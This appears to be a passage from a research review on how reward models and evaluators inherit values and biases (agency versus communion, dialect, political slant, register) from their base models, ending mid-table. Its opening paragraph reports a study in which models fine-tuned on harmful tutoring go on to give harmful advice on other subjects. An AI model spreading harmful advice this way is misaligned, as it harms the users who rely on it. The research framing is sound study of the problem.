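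A consistently malicious character should also behave badly on every task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each of three subjects with each of four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment spread easily between subjects but less easily between tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for instance, was more likely to give harmful financial tutoring than harmful medical critiques. Part of the reason is that some requests, such as summarising a passage about mathematics, leave little room for harm.

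Askin and colleagues also varied the pretraining data of a small model that learned artificial tasks. The tasks had two valid answers, one of which they designated as misaligned. As that answer's share of the pretraining data rose from about a third to 100%, its spread to other subjects after fine-tuning rose from 7% to 15% on the hardest task but stayed between 15% and 18% on the easiest. Pretraining data can change how far what a model learns from narrow fine-tuning spreads, but these tasks had no authors or harmful content, so the result does not show that personas are responsible.

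### From writing to scoring

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that write. A persona helps an assistant keep the words of its answer consistent, but a reward model returns a number and doesn't have to speak as anyone. One of the three reasons for reuse also doesn't apply to reward models, because a numerical score is not something a character in the pretraining text would say. Marks and colleagues expect that models might become less persona-like if their training objectives were harder to fit by adapting personas. The persona argument applies better to fine-tuned judges, which give their verdicts in words.

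A reward model inherits its base model's representations, and its scoring layer could use one that identifies a type of author. The toxic persona feature is a plausible candidate because it responds to text written by others and also affects what the model writes. The evidence for a representation of a helpful or truthful author is weaker. Joshi and colleagues predicted from Alpaca's hidden states whether its next answer would be truthful, but with an F1 score of only about 65%.

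A bundle of shallow cues could produce the same errors. The reward model might learn separate weights for truth, politeness and standard spelling, then add up the weighted cues. If good responses in the training data usually have all three, this sum ranks the pairs just as a persona would. It also scores "Ottawa" higher when the user asks for a wrong answer. The weights would depend on the training data, which could explain the uneven GENIES results.

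### Telling a persona from a bundle of cues

The two explanations make different predictions about traits that never appear in the reward model's training data. Researchers could pretrain two small language models, each on its own corpus of text from two invented groups of authors that spell certain words differently. In the first corpus, 90% of group A and 10% of group B say that a fictional island has four rivers, and the rest say six. In the second, half of each group says four and half says six. Each spelling and each claim appears as often in one corpus as in the other, so the corpora differ only in whether spelling predicts the claim about rivers.

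The researchers would then train a reward model from each language model, always preferring group A's spelling and never mentioning the island. Finally, they would compare the scores of "four" and "six" in responses without any of the distinctive spellings. A reward model that scores evidence of group A's authorship should prefer "four" in the first case by

$$\log\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \log\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 4.4$$

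points, and should have no preference in the second. A reward model that learned only the spelling should have no consistent preference in either.

The model could still prefer "four" without representing authors if it had merely linked a spelling and a belief that occurred in the same documents. A stricter test would put the spelling and the belief in separate documents, connected only by the author's name.

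Researchers could run a similar test on existing reward models by looking for a direction in the hidden state that represents the suspected persona, removing it and seeing which errors change. If one persona causes a reward model both to reject requested wrong answers and to accept popular misconceptions, removing it should reduce both kinds of error. If separate cues are responsible, removing the cue for truth should make the model reject fewer requested wrong answers but probably accept more misconceptions.

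## Values that reward models inherit from their base model

No one appears to have trained reward models from base models whose pretraining text differs in only one chosen feature. An easier test is to keep the preference data the same and change the base model. Where the preference labels don't determine which response should score higher, reward models built on different base models may rank the responses differently, and that difference should match a measurable difference between the base models.

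Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, ran this test on whether individual achievement or closeness to other people matters more, a question that most preference pairs probably don't address. Neither answer is a mistake, so the experiment is about where a default comes from, not whether it was intended.

### Scoring every one-word answer

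The method, exhaustive token search, comes from the group's earlier paper, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. The researchers took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2. Sorting the scores shows which one-token answers the model rates highest and lowest.

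Of two reward models from the same developer, the one based on Gemma 2 gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one based on Llama 3.2 to variants of "freedom". The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one. The 2025 paper attributes the first pattern to training for harmlessness and the second to training for helpfulness. But according to Christian and colleagues, both models were trained on the same preference data, so a difference in the labels cannot easily explain the contrast.

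The 2025 paper also compared the token rankings of ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma. On its own, base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two rankings were. It explained little further variation once the researchers included each model's position on the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. This may understate the base model's role, because leaderboard position and base model were related. Three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five, and all six Llama-based models were between 10th and 20th.

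### Agency and communion

Psychologists call two broad kinds of human concern, agency and communion, the "Big Two". Agency covers individual goals and is associated with words such as "freedom", "success" and "ability". Communion covers relationships and is associated with words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Christian and colleagues took nouns for both from a dictionary that psychologists compiled and validated (263 nouns according to the main text, 162 according to an appendix). They had the same ten reward models score each noun as an answer to 54 prompts.

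Half of the prompts were positive. They combined three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good") with three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word, which makes 27 prompts. The other 27 used "worst", "most bad" and "most terrible" instead.

On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The effect size was 0.40 to 0.43, measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. If the values are normally distributed, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

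The reversal matters because a model that simply gave high scores to words about relationships would also have ranked them higher as the "worst thing". Results were mixed for a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher on positive prompts and lower on negative ones, as expected. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher on both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than a value.

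The highest-scoring tokens matter most in practice, because further training pushes a language model towards them. On average, the top ten for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words. The top ten for the Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base model, because the reward models also differ in size, training data and training method. Three of the Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 to 8 billion.

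### The same difference before reward training

If reward models inherit the difference, it should already exist in their base models. Christian and colleagues therefore calculated the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 of the nouns as answers to the same prompts. On positive prompts, Llama ranked agency nouns higher than Gemma did and communion nouns lower. The pattern reversed on negative prompts, as it had in the reward models.

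The difference appeared in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions. The reported statistics imply that the interaction between model, type of word and type of prompt explains about 17% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the pretrained versions and 22% in the instruction-tuned ones. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the difference begins in pretraining, though instruction tuning may have strengthened it.

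Matching directions are weak evidence because, with only two families and one contrast between values, the reward models and their base models would match in direction half the time by chance. Christian and colleagues therefore also looked for the largest differences between the two language models without limiting the search to words about values.

### The difference between two models as a reward

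Their method relies on a result from reinforcement learning. When developers train a language model with a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Let $p_1(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to answer $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward. For a given prompt $x$, training looks for the probabilities $p_2(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y p_2(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p_2(y)\log\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)},$$

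where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives

$$p_2(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_1(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is whatever constant makes the sum come to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = c(x) + \beta \log\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)}, \qquad \text{with } c(x) = \beta \log Z.$$

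The constant $c(x)$ does not affect the ranking. (The paper's own first equation has $e^{\beta r}$, which would make the factor $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$, but the ranking is the same either way.)

DPO uses this formula to compare a model with the version it started from. Christian and colleagues apply it to two models, neither of which was trained from the other. As long as both models give every token a nonzero probability, there is a reward for which training would turn one into the other. The researchers could therefore ask which tokens would receive the highest and lowest rewards if training turned Gemma into Llama.

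In practice, the raw formula mostly finds junk. Suppose Gemma gives a stray code fragment a probability of one in a trillion, and Llama gives it one in ten million. The log ratio is 11.5, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.6, the log ratio is only 1.79. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability:

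$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p_1(y)+p_2(y)}{2}\,\log\frac{p_2(y)}{p_1(y)}.$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.35 × 1.79, or 0.63, and the code fragment scores about 0.0000006.

To check that the weighted score detects real changes in values, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then tried eight measures of the difference between the original and the copy. The weighted score tied for best at recovering the ten words.

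With Gemma 2 2B as the starting point and Llama 3.2 3B as the target, "Freedom" had the highest score, 0.504, of the 85,517 tokens that the two models share. "Love" had the second-lowest, −0.386, just above a formatting symbol. Because the search was unrestricted, coincidence is a much less convincing explanation. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

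The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, but this may be partly because larger models put more of their probability on one answer. Between Llama 3.2 3B and the largest Gemma model, "Love" scored −0.644 and the next-lowest token only −0.0009, which suggests that this Gemma model gives "Love" nearly all of its probability. If that probability is close to 1, Llama's must be about 0.4, since 0.7 × log 0.4 = −0.64. So "Love" is probably a common answer from Llama as well. The score identifies the words that most distinguish two models, and neither model necessarily ranks those words first.

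### Training both base models on the same preferences

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, keeping the data, the loss and all other settings the same. In one experiment they used the Skywork preference dataset, which has about 77,000 pairs, and saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps.

The difference was largest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few thousand steps, then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

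The preference data therefore affected the ranking, but not enough to remove the difference. This may be because once both models fit most of the pairs, further training did little to make them agree on questions that the pairs barely covered.

To see whether more data would help, the researchers trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered, but its source made little difference. Two comparisons in the table turned out differently.

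| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma (Skywork data) | 77,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Llama and Qwen | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | More than 630,000 | Remains, and is large |

About 100,000 pairs is unlikely to be a general threshold, because the number needed should depend on how many of the pairs bear on the question. If one pair in a thousand favours agency over communion or the reverse, a set of 13,000 contains 13 informative examples and a set of 106,000 contains 106. A dataset that addressed the question directly might need far fewer pairs. The GENIES reward models had only about 650 training examples each, so defaults from the base model could have influenced them much more.

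Every run went through its data twice, so runs with more data also trained for more steps, from about 1,600 for the smallest set to 13,000 for the largest. Extra steps alone probably don't explain the result, since the difference in the Skywork run stopped narrowing well before the end. But there seems to have been only one run for each combination, and Eisenstein and colleagues had found that changing the random seed can change which response a reward model ranks first.

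The reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between it and the Llama-based model did not narrow during training on the Skywork data and may have widened. Christian and colleagues do not report whether Qwen's own probabilities show the same preference. Checking this would be useful, because a match in a third model family would make it less likely that the similarity between base models and reward models is due to chance.

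The reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs come from another group, which used a different method. It keeps the base model's word-predicting layer and adds a term to the loss (a regulariser) to preserve the model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that this could also preserve the base model's values. The "love" and "freedom" models in the original example belong to this series, so the contrast between them may be sharper than it would be between ordinary reward models.

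### Base models and value trade-offs in models that write

Studies of models that write answers also find that differences between base models survive fine-tuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for every combination.

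Itzhak and colleagues then compared two ways of grouping the resulting models. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits, with 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. The pretrained model therefore mattered more, but the groups it produced still overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so differences in pretraining text may not be the only cause. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

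Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, followed values during preference training. They described situations such as a friend asking about a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five. The model had to choose what the speaker would say from eight options, made up of four descriptions and their negations, such as "not amazing". The researchers fitted the choices to a model of polite speech in which a speaker weighs three goals:

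$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The informational term $U_{\text{inf}}$ is higher when the listener can work out the true rating, and the social term $U_{\text{soc}}$ is higher when the words make the listener feel good. The presentational term $U_{\text{pre}}$ is higher when the speaker seems to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. A separate parameter, $\phi$, describes that balance, from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative).

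One study trained instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on two preference datasets with two methods, DPO and PPO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model), for eight combinations in total. The weights the models put on informational, social and presentational goals changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasises harmlessness led to more weight on the social goal. But throughout training, Qwen put more weight on the informational goal than Llama did, and less on the presentational one.

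The exception was $\phi$, which ended near 0.7 in all four PPO combinations. With DPO, it ended close to 1 for Qwen and lower for Llama. The PPO runs may have converged because they all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and is one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested. A value inherited by one reward model could spread this way to language models from other families, although Murthy and colleagues did not test that explanation.

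The two studies' results are not fully consistent. Among the reward models, the Qwen-based one most strongly favoured communion values such as love. Among the models that wrote answers, Qwen generally put less weight than Llama on making the listener feel good. The model sizes and tasks differed, and valuing love is not the same as being kind about a cake. Still, we would expect more agreement if a base model passed on one broad character that included warmth. The results fit better with base models passing on several narrower preferences that do not always occur together.

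### Pretraining or instruction tuning

All of Christian and colleagues' training runs began with instruction-tuned models, so the inherited values could have come from instruction tuning as well as from pretraining. The probabilities from the pretrained versions show that the difference between Llama and Gemma existed before instruction tuning, but they don't show how much of what the reward models inherited came from each stage.

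Other values change a great deal after pretraining. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tested the language model Olmo 3 on 43,960 questions that each involve choosing between two values. Olmo 3's developers released a copy of it from every stage of training. The model's values changed most during instruction tuning and DPO. Values related to safety became more prominent during instruction tuning and less prominent during DPO.

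Sycophancy seems to depend even more on later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never changed their answers to match a misleading cue, such as a user's opinion. Their hidden states contained a weak trace of the bias. Later training amplified this trace three- to fivefold and made it affect the answers.

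The preference data can also matter more than the base model. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion on questions the models could otherwise judge correctly. Two Skywork reward models of similar size, trained the same way, did so 31% of the time when based on Llama 3.1 and 24% when based on Qwen 3. Another developer's reward model, also based on Llama 3.1, did so 58% of the time. Changing the developer, and with it the preference data and training method, therefore made a larger difference (27 percentage points) than changing the base model (7 points). The comparison is approximate because each reward model was tested on its own set of questions.

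The distinction between pretraining and later training is becoming less clear. Qwen 2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and to write some of it. A preference in the Qwen 2.5 base model could therefore have come from an older model's instruction tuning.

### From single words to pretraining text

It is possible to score every one-word answer, but reward models normally score whole paragraphs, so a small preference for the word "freedom" may not affect the score of a long answer about tax law. The 2025 paper also used an automated search to find high-scoring answers of several tokens, which showed similar patterns. But neither paper tested whether Llama-based reward models favour agency in ordinary responses, or whether language models trained with them give different advice.

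Christian and colleagues did not link the difference between Llama and Gemma to the pretraining text, which is a more serious gap for understanding what pretraining contributes. The two families differ in architecture, vocabulary and training method as well as in their data, and the study did not count how often freedom or love came up in either model's pretraining data. The general frequency of these words in English cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both families. Differences between the two corpora might explain it, if they made agency easier to read out of one model and communion out of the other, but no one has measured this.

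Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) come closest to connecting reward models with the contents of the pretraining data in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained reward models from 40 chat models on the same preferences and tried to predict each one's accuracy. As a rough measure of the chat models' pretraining data, they calculated the average probability that each chat model gave to samples of code, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer pages. Including these averages cut the prediction error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

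However, a chat model can give Wikipedia text a high probability because it is a better language model, even if it wasn't trained on more of Wikipedia. The study also predicted accuracy, not values. Models with public pretraining data, such as OLMo, would allow a more direct test. Researchers could count how often the data presents freedom or love as the best thing in life, change that frequency in a small pretraining run, and check whether reward models built on the resulting model change their rankings to match.

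## Register, dialect and political slant in fine-tuned evaluators

In one experiment, researchers varied the political slant of the pretraining text and kept the labels the same, though they used classifiers instead of reward models. Most other studies of slant test finished evaluators, where the slant may come from the pretraining text, the annotators' opinions, or the responses the annotators compared, for example if the better responses were usually also more formal.

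### Partisan text with the same labels

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining RoBERTa-base on four separate collections: left-leaning news, right-leaning news, and posts from left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums. To study ordinary partisan text, they first removed posts that a classifier flagged as hateful. The two Reddit collections held roughly 35 million and 47 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the about 30 billion words in RoBERTa's original pretraining data.

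On a political questionnaire's social scale, which runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative), RoBERTa's score moved from 2.97 to −3.03 after further training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most of the other shifts were small.

The researchers then fine-tuned the original model and the four variants on the same labels with the same settings, using about 77,000 examples for hate speech and 21,000 for misinformation. On hate speech, all five models had an overall accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%. On misinformation, the original scored 88.8%, the left-leaning variants 88.6% (news) and 87.8% (Reddit), and the right-leaning variants 86.5% (news) and 86.0% (Reddit). Pretraining may have mattered more for misinformation because it had fewer labels, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

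The variants differed more on hate speech against particular groups:

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9% | 89.8% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2% | 90.0% | 88.9% | 88.4% |
| Christians | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% | 87.7% |
| Men | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| White people | 86.2% | 85.1% | 86.4% | 86.9% |

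Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at detecting hate speech against minorities and right-leaning models are better at detecting it against dominant groups. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The right-leaning Reddit model had the lowest accuracy on hate speech against men, and the two news models were almost equally accurate on hate speech against white people.

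A less accurate model can also catch more abuse. The right-leaning Reddit model caught 87.4% of the hate speech against Black people, the most of the four. Its accuracy was low because only 76.4% of the posts it flagged were hateful, compared with 82.4% for the left-leaning news model. A moderator using it would remove more harmless posts. For hate speech against Christians, the difference was in how much the models caught. The right-leaning models caught 79% to 82% of it, while both left-leaning models caught 74%.

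Feng and colleagues report that models detecting misinformation were stricter with outlets from the opposite political side. The left-leaning news model averaged 87% accuracy on five left-leaning outlets and 91% on five right-leaning ones, but the second group could have been easier. Comparing models on the same outlet avoids that problem. When the right-leaning models flagged an item from the *Huffington Post*, the *New York Times* or CNN, they were right more often than the left-leaning models. There was no such pattern on Fox News, where the two right-leaning models had the highest and the lowest precision. Some of the samples were probably very small, since the left-leaning news model's score of 96.30% for *National Review* is what 26 correct answers out of 27 would give.

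### What the shared labels rule out

Prejudiced annotators could make all four variants worse on one group, but they can't explain why the variants differ, because every variant learned from the same annotations. Suppose the accuracy of model $m$ on group $g$ is

$$A_{m,g} = s_m + q_g + e_{m,g},$$

where $s_m$ is the model's general skill, $q_g$ reflects how hard the group's examples are and how good their labels are, and $e_{m,g}$ is whatever is specific to that model and group. Subtracting one group's accuracy from another's removes $s_m$, and comparing that difference between two models removes $q_g$. For the Reddit models, using hate speech against Black people and white people, this gives

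$$(89.84 - 85.13) - (88.03 - 86.86) = 3.54 \text{ points}.$$

The same calculation for the news models gives 1.25 points. If the equation holds, these differences come from the added text or from chance. Chance could account for much of the smaller difference, because even overall scores varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points between runs, and scores for single groups are based on fewer examples.

The design can't show which property of the text was responsible. Left-leaning and right-leaning forums differ in vocabulary and subject matter as well as opinion, and a model pretrained on more text about Christianity may classify posts about Christians more accurately for that reason alone. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports an effect of this kind in classifiers for Nigerian Twitter. A model pretrained on Nigerian tweets did significantly better than one with the same architecture pretrained on the same amount of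 data from tweets in general.

Steed et al. (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found less influence from pretraining. Reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning did little to reduce the classifier's discriminatory behaviour, and biases in the fine-tuning data explained the disparities better. This is compatible with the results for partisan text. If the labelled data contain a bias, fine-tuning can reintroduce it after it has been removed from the base model. Pretraining still mattered, because simple changes to how often terms occurred together in the fine-tuning data didn't work on pretrained models.

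A prompt can produce partisan differences without further training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B flagged more attacks on the left when given a left-wing persona and more on the right when given a right-wing one. Since these models could already apply either standard, partisan pretraining may change a classifier's default standard as well as the information it learns.

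### African American Language in reward models

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and used rules to convert the prompts and responses into the dialect. "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

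A reward model that scored responses only on content would be equally accurate on both versions. All 17 models were less accurate on the dialect version, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average), and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the question about the PIN, one model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the response that gave away the PIN higher in the dialect.

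The researchers also compared each response's scores in the two varieties. All 17 models scored the standard version higher, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) from 0.44 to 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in the dialect, so using them to train a chatbot would encourage it to answer dialect speakers in standard English.

The results were different for 2,365 pairs of texts written by people or transcribed from their speech, most of them tweets paired with standard English rewrites. Nine models scored the dialect higher, six scored standard English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts came without prompts and were unlike chatbot responses, which may have affected the scores. But the conversion rules may also have exaggerated the bias in the main test. Dialect speakers rated texts converted by the pronunciation rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only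 3.01 for naturalness. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) warns that tests using artificial dialect text usually underestimate real effects, but here the converted texts showed more bias than the texts from people.

Pairing the texts rules out content differences as the cause, provided the conversion preserved meaning. It doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from those of annotators or response data, because the 17 models differ in all three. A useful control would be to score standard English with a similar number of random misspellings, to see how much of the penalty is for unfamiliar spelling in general.

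Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, used such a control on pretrained models. Rewriting a question in dialect changed the training gradient about as much as deleting 15% of its characters. The dialect was also harder for the nine pretrained models to predict, by 0.56 nats per token, which makes its perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

That difficulty did not lead to a consistent penalty in the ten reward models that Yang tested. Yang took reasoning problems from an existing benchmark that has each one in standard English and in the dialect, and paired both versions with the same answer. On average, the reward models gave slightly higher scores with standard English for algorithm problems and with the dialect for logic and planning problems. For one developer's reward models, the preference reversed between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of an 8B Llama model, so pretraining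 alone did not determine its direction. Yang varied the question and not the response, so the results don't contradict the penalty for responses in dialect.

Yang also scored single tokens as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in standard texts, such as "Calculate". But these words also differ in meaning, so the comparison is weak evidence of a preference for dialect.

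### Why scarce data need not teach a penalty

Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets and suggest that this partly explains the drop in accuracy. Scarcity can leave a reward model with too little training on the dialect, but it doesn't directly teach the model to penalise it, because each training step depends on how the chosen response differs from the rejected one. If neither response in any pair uses the dialect, a penalty has to come from the base model or from a related feature that the labels do reward. For instance, if the preferred responses contain fewer spelling mistakes, a reward model could learn from them to penalise misspellings and treat "buildin" as one, even though no annotator had judged a text in the dialect.

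The same reasoning applies to American and British English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted 1,813 pairs of variants, including spellings such as "-ize" and "-ise". American spellings made up 73% to 87% in six pretraining corpora, and American forms made up 81% in public data for preferences, reward models and safety. American forms were also easier for pretrained models to predict. If a reward model favoured American spelling, either pretraining or reward-model training could be responsible. However, the 81% share would not directly produce that preference unless American forms were more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones.

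*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for this kind of imbalance in other features of style. All four reward models in the study had trained on the Skywork preference data. In 2,500 examples from that data, some features were more common in the preferred responses, and the reward models often relied on these features more than people did. This is evidence that the data is a source of the biases, but it doesn't explain why the models exaggerated them.

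### Political slant after training for truth

Opinions are less likely to cause slant when the labels concern facts. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They started from three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data, and used four datasets covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by chatbots. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

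Left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher, but annotators' opinions could explain that result.

The researchers found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other truth datasets, and removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that used only three-word sequences, to test whether false statements and right-leaning ones were worded similarly. It showed a similar slant on the chatbot-written facts but no clear relationship on the other three datasets. Shallow differences in wording therefore probably don't explain most of the slant, though subtler differences could remain.

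Pretraining data is a plausible source of political slant. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, classified a sample of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, and labelled 4.46% of documents as left-leaning and 1.75% as right-leaning. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data of three model families correlated at 0.88 with the stances in the models' output. But the stances in the corpora were similar, so the comparison doesn't test how a corpus with the opposite slant would affect a model. The classifiers were also language models, which may have slants of their own.

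Fulay and colleagues do not settle where the political slant comes from, and their test statements may have contributed to it. GPT-3.5 wrote both the left-leaning and the right-leaning statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones sound more like facts. Some political claims also depend on facts, so a reward model that had learned truth correctly might not score both sides equally.

The slant also varied by topic. Adding the study's overall and topic-specific estimates gives left-leaning statements a 0.23-point advantage on labour unions and right-leaning statements a 0.15-point advantage on the death penalty. A reward model that had adopted the persona of a typical left-leaning author should have scored left-leaning statements higher on both topics, so the results fit better with separate associations for each topic.

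### How common each register is

If common registers become defaults, it matters how much of each a model reads. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by format, a category close to register. They also measured how two widely used quality filters change the mixture:

| Format | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
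|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

These shares are hard to compare with those of Myntti and colleagues, who used other categories and allowed a document to belong to several.

*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two language models used as graders penalised informal language more than any other feature of style it tested, even when the prompt told them not to. It suggests the common explanation that models are trained mostly on formal text and associate informality with poor quality. In the unfiltered crawl, however, blogs and comment sections make up 31% of the text, twice as much as news, knowledge articles and academic writing combined. After the FineWeb-Edu filter,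 those formal categories make up 32%, and blogs and comment sections 21%. The explanation therefore depends on how developers filtered the text, unless the association with poor quality contributes more to the bias than the amount of informal text does.

Myntti and colleagues have already made base models that researchers could use to test this. They pretrained 12 models with the same architecture, each on text from a single register or a narrow mixture of registers, and found large differences in the models' abilities. Training a reward model from each on the same preferences would show whether register also affects what the reward models favor, though the differences in ability would complicate the comparison.

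Filters can also pass one evaluator's preferences to another. The FineWeb-Edu filter is a small language model fine-tuned to imitate Llama 3 70B's ratings of educational value. If those ratings favour formal writing for its style, base models later trained on the filtered data will learn from more of it, and so will the evaluators built from those models.

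## Choosing training examples that separate the intended concept from its rivals

Few developers can pretrain a new base model to get rid of an unwanted default concept, but all of them choose their labelled examples. In the earlier comparison of truth and instruction-following, only a disambiguating example gave the two reward models different losses. If each model scores the response it favours $m$ points higher, such a pair raises the loss of the model that the label contradicts, relative to the other's, by

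$$-\log\sigma(-m) + \log\sigma(m) = m.$$

With $a$ pairs whose labels match only the intended concept and $b$ pairs whose labels match only the rival,

$$\text{loss(rival)} - \text{loss(intended)} = (a-b)\,m.$$

Dataset size does not appear in this formula. Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel likewise write in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* that more data from the same distribution cannot fix a network's reliance on spurious correlations. General preference data can still help, but slowly, as in Christian and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Gemma.

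How large $a-b$ has to be depends on how much easier the rival is to extract from the base model, or how many fewer bits it takes to specify. The formula does not give this size.

### A procedure for finding the missing pairs

A developer can estimate these counts before training anything:

1. List the likely rivals. For a general reward model, these include probable text, the helpful persona, length and register.
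2. Score both responses in every pair by each rival. The base model supplies perplexities, a word count supplies length, and a register classifier supplies formality. For the persona, the developer can ask a language model which response a helpful expert more probably wrote, without showing it the instruction.
3. Cross-tabulate the scores against the labels, by noting whether each rival favours the chosen response or the rejected one. Four rivals give 16 cells.
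4. Add pairs to the cells where rivals favour the rejected response.
5. Hold out some of those pairs, including at least one whole cell, for testing.

The table applies this to 10,000 invented pairs. A tick means the rival favours the chosen response, and a cross means it favours the rejected one.

| Probable text | Helpful persona | Longer | More formal | Before | After | Held out of "after" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
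| ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 4,400 | 2,650 | 0 |
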